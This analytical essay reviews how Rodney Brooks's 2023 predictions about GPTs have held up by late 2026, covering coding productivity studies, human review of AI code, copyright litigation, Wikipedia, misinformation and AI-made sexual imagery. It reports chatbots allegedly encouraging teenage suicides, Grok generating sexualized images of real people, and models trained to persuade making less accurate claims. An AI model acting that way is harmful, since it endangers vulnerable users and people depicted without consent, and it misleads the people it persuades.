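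The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than the total, so developers apparently did not game the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. But the company was an unusually favourable place for AI. It set no limit on spending, and its bill for the coding tool Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. He and colleagues also could not measure what the extra code was worth.

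*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) addresses that question more directly. It uses records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and matches each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the cumulative effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task alone.

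| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues' explanation is that a release needs human work as well as code, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another, at 0.25, which is low. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, the output is *Y* = (½*C*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>, where *C* is code, *H* is human effort and both start at 1. If *C* rises to 2.8 while *H* stays the same, *Y* rises only to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. More powerful models will therefore do little for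 the number of releases unless they also take over some of the reviewing, testing and deciding, or write code that needs less of that work.

Unlike the METR trial, this study is very large and covers several generations of tools, but it was not randomized, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start an ambitious project. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their earlier activity and ran placebo tests with non-AI tools to guard against this. Their data covers mostly public code, so the study provides little evidence about software that firms write for their own use.

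The results conflict less than they seem to. METR timed fixed tasks in old, demanding projects with the tools of early 2025, while the larger studies counted output, included newer tools and let people choose how to use them. A study by He and colleagues found the same contrast inside one company, where adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 but by a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones. So at the end of 2025 there was good evidence that experts and users had overrated AI's usefulness for programming. By December 2026 the gains looked real and sometimes large, but counts of code greatly exaggerated them.

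### Building familiar software from scratch

The difference between old and new code also bears on prediction 5, that it would become easier to build from scratch a software stack much like an existing one. An experiment that Becker and colleagues describe comes close to testing this. Participants had to write a basic HTTP server, a program that sends web pages to browsers, and automatic tests checked whether it worked. AI made them 56 percent faster. Becker and colleagues regard the task as unrepresentative of real work, partly because the models had probably seen a lot of similar code in training. That is a fair objection to using the task as a measure of programming in general, but prediction 5 is specifically about software that resembles existing software.

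Larger-scale evidence is consistent with this. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of repositories grew from about 500 to more than 1,000 between 2024 and 2026, and the gains were greatest in the newer ones, although these also used more modern technology. Demirer and colleagues found that new applications accelerated sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store from mid-2025, with a milder acceleration on Google Play and little change on the download site SourceForge. These figures don't measure how closely the new programs resembled older ones, but prediction 5 has very probably come true, whether or not such copies infringe copyright.

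The new applications have not found many users. Total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share of new applications failed to reach even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the applications are poor or people need more time to discover them. This doesn't count against Brooks, who predicted only that building would become easier. Programs that nobody uses have little utility, so the finding supports his view that the hype overestimates utility.

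### Is there still a person in the loop?

Brooks predicted that successful uses of GPTs would always have a person in the loop. This can be tested only if "in the loop" is read narrowly, to mean that someone filters, corrects or acts on the output before it takes effect. In 2023 nearly everyone who programmed with AI worked this way, because they had to copy the code out of the chat window and try it.

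People now intervene less often while the models work. METR found that some programmers ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, which made it hard for them to report how long a task had taken. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 mostly came from a single prompt. However, Demirer and colleagues found that agents working alone added comparatively little to developers' earlier gains. Agents that worked alongside the developer had raised the cumulative increase in commits from 40 to 140 percent, and agents working alone raised it to 180 percent.

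The figures on code review are more troubling for Brooks. By April 2026, AI had written about 90 percent of the pull requests at the company in He and colleagues' study. The share that any human reviewed had fallen from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed had risen from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviewers left a written comment on about 21 percent, down from 39, and approved roughly half without comment.

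Checking an agent's finished result should count as being in the loop, even if the agent has worked alone for hours, provided that the check comes before the result takes effect and could lead someone to reject it. Setting the agent a goal should not count, because then every tool that a person switches on would qualify and the forecast would be trivially true. An approval without comments is ambiguous, since the reviewer may have read the work carefully or not at all. An AI reviewer does not count as a person in the loop. About a third of the pull requests had no human reviewer, but the developers who submitted them may have read the code first, which the review records would not show.

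Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and code authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But reversals are a crude measure, as He and colleagues point out, because they miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Brooks's forecast still describes most of the work at this company, but it probably no longer holds without exception, which is a serious problem because the forecast says "always".

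Brooks's January 2026 scorecard mentioned legal briefs and opinions that contained precedents invented by LLMs. Each had a person in the loop, often a highly trained one who was professionally responsible for the text. These cases don't refute Brooks, because he said a person was necessary for success, not sufficient. He also warned in 2023 that GPTs are dangerous when the person "doesn't know they are supposed to be in the loop", but a lawyer who signs a brief surely does know. More likely, the text was fluent and the citations looked plausible, so the people responsible saw no reason to look anything up. A rule that requires only a human signature will not change that.

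### Does a reliable model have to be boxed in?

Brooks's failed attempt to get ChatGPT's help with Apple's M1 chip shows why programmers have had an easier time than lawyers. In the January 2026 scorecard he added that ChatGPT's answers included calls to library functions with plausible names, and that the linker, the program that connects code to its libraries, reported an error because they did not exist. A made-up case in a legal brief triggers no such error, so it stays there until a person checks.

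In 2023 Brooks had to run the linker and read the error himself, but a coding agent can do both. The Cursor agent that programmers in METR's study used in 2025 could search and edit files, run commands, and correct its own errors without constant help. If the model calls a function that doesn't exist, the error message is added to the text it uses to produce its next attempt. Compilers, linkers, test suites and the proof checker Lean fit Brooks's description of a box because they are outside the model and check what it produces.

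This supports the first half of prediction 2, that reliable applications have to be boxed in. The second half, that the box will severely limit the model's "creativity", has held up badly. Brooks seems to have imagined a box that restricts what a model may say, as when a bank's chatbot can discuss only accounts. A test suite instead rejects programs that fail and leaves the model free to try any approach that might pass. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture passed Lean's checks with a construction that an expert found completely new. In ordinary programming, agents also have more freedom than ChatGPT had in 2023, because they can change files and run commands. At He and colleagues' company, output of new features grew faster than output as a whole.

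A defender of Brooks could reply that this works only where an easy and trustworthy check exists. Business plans and short stories have no equivalent of a linker, and even for code, passing tests shows only that a program does what the tests cover. For work without such a check, prediction 2 remains open, and anyone who wants reliability may have to restrict the model or pay a person to check its output.

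In January 2026, Brooks rated boxing in LLMs above training them more. His main example was the rapid improvement in 2025 of coding assistants, which he described as specialized LLMs in a "high impact, but narrow use field". He also credited Google's Gemini with linking to its sources so that users could check them. He expected new companies to specialize in controlling LLMs, and one was already advertising on San Francisco buses.

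Coding assistants are a poor example for this argument, because their developers improved the training and the box together. The same kind of test that catches a bad program in use can also provide the reward in reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to write fewer bad programs. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects on developers' output tracked the timing of major model launches, which suggests that better models mattered. This evidence is not decisive, because new models often arrive with new tools. When He and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of three launches, they found an apparent effect just as large for a made-up launch in a month with no real one. Nobody has yet separated the contributions of training and boxing in, and Brooks credits the box more confidently than his evidence supports.

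## Wikipedia, copyright, misinformation and pornography: court records, counts and incident reports

Brooks's five remaining predictions mostly concern people who may not have chosen to use a GPT, such as readers, artists, voters and anyone whose photograph a stranger can alter. Programmers who work with coding agents, by contrast, have chosen to use them. Brooks wrote in the essay that anyone who deals with a GPT's output without having decided to is "the product being hoodwinked". The evidence on these predictions is patchier than the evidence on programming, and much of it comes from litigants, campaigners and companies with a stake in the answer.

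### Wikipedia as the standard authority

Brooks's prediction that Wikipedia would become the "rock solid authority on just about everything" is a strong claim. The fair test is whether the teachers, journals and courts that used to refuse it as a source now routinely accept it. A large readership or heavy use by AI companies would not be enough to confirm the prediction.

Human visits to Wikipedia have fallen by about 8 percent, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. Visits had seemed steady until the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, improved its bot detection after finding that a spike in traffic from Brazil in May 2025 came from bots designed to look human. The Foundation blames chatbots trained on its articles and search engines that summarize them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous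 Decline in Human Visitors*.

Page views are a poor measure of authority. When Pew Research Center (2026) analysed them, it added its own bot filters and left out the article on Cleopatra, whose count was inflated because Google's voice assistant used her as an example query.

AI systems also depend heavily on Wikipedia. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that pay for fast, bulk access to Wikipedia's articles. But some of Wikipedia's appeal to developers has little to do with trust. It is huge, well organized, available in many languages and free to reuse. When a chatbot repeats a fact from Wikipedia without naming the source, the reader learns to trust the chatbot rather than Wikipedia.

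Brooks's reason for the prediction has held up better than the prediction itself, as Wikipedia's editors have since defended the human verification he was counting on. On March 20, 2026, they banned the use of LLMs to write or rewrite articles in the English-language edition, on the grounds that such text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The vote was 40 to 2, according to Quartz. Adair (2026) notes in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the earlier rule had covered only new articles generated from scratch. Editors may still use a model to polish their own prose, provided it adds no content, and to translate from a language they know well enough to check. The German-language edition had adopted its own ban in February by a majority of almost two-thirds, according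 to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

Editors voted for the ban, but they may not be able to enforce it. Some people naturally write like an LLM, so the guideline warns reviewers not to act on style alone. Volunteers must therefore check the substance, and administrators were already overwhelmed by LLM-related reports before the ban. The Foundation fears that fewer visits will mean fewer volunteers and donors. If so, AI companies may be weakening the verification that makes Wikipedia useful to them.

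One reader also objected in a 2023 comment under the essay that Wikipedia's own rules bar editors from citing one Wikipedia article as a source for another, because anyone can change an article at any time. The reader suggested that a "Last Stable Version", approved by a group of principal editors, would help. University guides still commonly advise students to use Wikipedia to find sources and then cite those sources. The prediction has not come true as long as that advice and Wikipedia's rule stand, but its deadline is 2030.

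### Chatbots that harmed their users

The first claim in prediction 3 is that GPT applications used for creativity will keep having "horrible edge cases". One well-documented case after March 2023 is enough to count the claim as a hit.

The case that best fits the prediction involves Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, because role-play with a fictional character is plainly a creative use. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of the characters, died by suicide. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility. The Raine case fits the prediction less well because he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork.

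Complaints are one side's account, and a settlement establishes no facts. But OpenAI conceded in 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which supports Brooks more directly. Brooks had argued that no team could find and patch every unusual case, and a conversation that goes on for weeks is very hard to test in advance. Lawsuits cannot show how common such failures are, but Brooks's claim holds even if they are rare.

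### Are the models stealing from artists?

Brooks also predicted that what these applications create would "often arguably be stealing" from people who get no acknowledgement. He was writing about the output, but most of the litigation is about the copying that developers do to train a model. A company can break the law when it obtains a book, even if the model it then builds never repeats a line of it.

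In the United States the usual defence is fair use, for which a court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was taken, and the effect on the market for the original. The clearest application to LLMs so far is *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), in which the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled partly for and partly against the three authors who sued.

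Anthropic had built a permanent library of books in two ways. It downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate collections, at least five million of them from one called Library Genesis. Later it spent many millions of dollars on printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It then copied selections from the library to train its Claude models. The judge treated these as separate uses and reached three conclusions:

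- Training was fair use, because turning books into a system that writes new text was "transformative — spectacularly so".
- Scanning the purchased books was fair use for a humbler reason. Anthropic had replaced a paper copy that it owned with a digital one, and had not added to the number of copies or passed any on.
- Keeping the pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic could have bought those books, and a later lawful purpose did not excuse taking them.

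In this ruling, the difference between pirated and purchased books is how Anthropic got them and why it kept them, not what the model learned from them. Under this reasoning, an author whose novel Anthropic bought second-hand and scanned has no claim, even if the novel shaped Claude's prose as much as a pirated one did.

Many artists will find that unsatisfying, so Brooks's word "arguably" fits well. The judge's own findings help explain their dissatisfaction. Anthropic valued such books for their creative expression, because customers wanted Claude to write as compellingly as the authors. It could have paid staff writers to produce good examples instead, but that would have cost more.

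The order has almost no bearing on his claim about output, however. The authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their work. The judge assumed, as they contended, that the models had memorized books almost word for word, but Anthropic had placed software between the models and users to filter the output. This software is a box in Brooks's sense, and it helped Anthropic in court.

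Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, July 20, 2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, before fees and costs, which is four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. The list is much shorter than seven million partly because it includes only books that had a standard identifying number and a timely copyright registration. By April, rightsholders had claimed 91.3 percent of the works. They gave up claims about past copying and training but kept any claims about Claude's output. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed and calls the settlement the largest recovery ever in a copyright suit.

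Other judges may not follow the *Bartz* reasoning on training. Two days after that order, another judge of the same court also ruled for a developer, Meta, but warned that authors could win later cases by showing that AI-written books were flooding the market for theirs. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time and rejected the fair use defence. The defendant, Ross Intelligence, had used summaries of legal points from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train a competing search engine, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the doctrine of merger, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

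The Ross ruling is little help in judging Brooks's predictions. The search engine found existing court opinions and created no new content, and the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling does suggest that courts will be less forgiving when a product competes directly with the work it was trained on.

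A larger test is pending in New York, where a judge is handling about a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, including suits by the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*. In September the parties asked him to decide fair use without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The US government has backed the companies' fair use defense of training, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

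In this litigation, OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 833,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one chat a week and the rate held, there would be roughly 1,400 such outputs a week. That matters to a publisher, but the rate is too low to call "often". The figure comes from a defendant's brief and doesn't include close paraphrase.

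European courts have paid more attention to what the systems produce. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorized song lyrics and ChatGPT reproduced them. Another German ruling went against the music generator Suno in August 2026, according to Euronews' *German court rules AI music generator Suno broke copyright rules* (2026). In November, Szpunar (2026), an adviser to the European Union's highest court, examined a publisher's complaint about Google's Gemini in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*. To answer some questions, Gemini retrieves news articles and adds their text to the model's input. Szpunar regards that as an online use of the articles, separate from training. The opinion, which does not bind the court, suggests that Google could be liable for infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

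Authors and publishers are arguing the point in courts on two continents, so this half of the prediction already holds. The stronger claim, that the output often infringes copyright, remains unproven. It may never be provable for imitation of style, the borrowing that artists resent most, because copyright protects only particular works.

### Copyright in code

In prediction 6, Brooks expects confusion about whether code infringes copyright to drive growth in companies that certify software as clean. The confusion is real and predates the essay. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022, four months before the essay, because the coding assistant Copilot could reproduce open-source code without the credit that its licence required. In 2024 the judge dismissed their claim about missing copyright information because they had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies.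 He let a claim for breach of the licences continue and allowed the programmers to ask an appeals court whether copies have to be identical.

A dispute arose in March 2026 over chardet, a widely used library that works out how a text file is encoded. Its maintainer had Claude rewrite it and released the result under a more permissive licence. The library's original author objected that the maintainer had no right to do so. Copyright protects the way a program is written but not what it does, so programmers have long made lawful substitutes by the "clean room" method: one team describes what the program does, and a second team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from the description. Chardet's code was very probably in Claude's training data, and it is unsettled whether the rewrite can still count as clean-room work. The US Copyright Office does not register material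 that a machine wrote without enough human authorship, so the maintainer may also have no copyright in the new code to license.

As rewriting becomes easier, disputes like this should become more common. It is less clear that anyone is making money by certifying code. Firms such as Black Duck were scanning software for unlicensed code two decades before the essay. Synopsys, which owned Black Duck, agreed in 2024 to sell the division that contained it for up to $2.1 billion. That division also sold tools for finding security flaws, so the price is weak evidence of demand for copyright checks.

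Developers have also offered customers a substitute for outside certification. Since 2023 Microsoft has promised to defend commercial customers who are sued over Copilot's output, if they leave its safeguards on, and GitHub has a filter that blocks suggestions matching public code. A company with such a promise has less reason to pay a certifier. Brooks was right about the confusion, but he seems to have overlooked that the sellers of the tools might take on the risk themselves. Showing that certification has grown would require the certifiers' sales figures for that service, separate from their security business.

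### Misinformation and expertise

Prediction 8 makes a claim about volume and a claim about effect, and the evidence for them points in different directions.

People clearly produce far more false material with AI now than they did in early 2023. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had identified 49 sites made up largely of AI-written articles by May 2023 and more than 1,200 two years later. These counts include only the sites its staff found, and they don't measure how many people read them. Many of the sites exist to collect advertising money, whereas Brooks predicted deliberate campaigns.

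Brooks made a much stronger claim about the effect, writing that the noise would "drown out any signal at all". The elections of 2024 were the first large test. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI-made political content from around the world and found that half, such as speeches that campaigns had translated with AI, had no deceptive intent. They argued that most of the deceptive items could have been replicated cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated that year. Both findings include only content that someone recognized as AI-made, so they probably miss the best fakes. They also predate the far more capable models available at the US midterms of November 2026.

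Experiments give more reason to worry. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 models and measured how far their opinions moved. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and instructing it well did so by as much as 27 percent. When these methods made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate. Brooks feared something close to this when he wrote about persuasive evidence made up by a GPT. But the participants were paid to talk to the models, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

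Language models can also counter misinformation. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4, which used facts to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop lasted at least two months.

Surveys also don't show the collapse in trust that Brooks expected. In Pew's polls, 87 percent of American adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, 73 percent in late 2023 and 76 percent a year later. Most of the fall came during the pandemic, before ChatGPT could have had much influence. These polls cover only Americans' confidence in one kind of expert, but noise that drowned out every signal should have had some visible effect on it. On this evidence, Brooks was right about the noise but has so far been wrong about its effects.

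### New categories of pornography

Whether prediction 9 has come true depends on whether a "category" is a new kind of material or a new way of making and spreading it. The obvious candidate, sexual imagery of real people made without their consent, is not a new kind of material, because people were already making it with face-swapping software in 2017. Sexual conversation with a chatbot is not new either, since the maker of the companion app Replika had restricted it in February 2023, a month before the essay.

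Making sexualized images of real people has become much easier. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people, and Grok posted the results publicly. The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. The group is not a neutral observer, since X sued it in 2023, and "sexualized" is a broader category than pornography or images of people who had not consented. Even a much smaller number would far exceed what specialist software had produced in so short a time.

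Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and X restricted the feature. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, had already made it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In Britain, a law against creating such images, or asking someone else to, took effect in February 2026.

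These laws are the best evidence that Brooks was right, because legislators now treat AI-made sexual images of real people as a distinct harm that older offences did not adequately cover. But the prediction can count as correct only on the loose reading, which credits him with expecting growth in something that had already begun.
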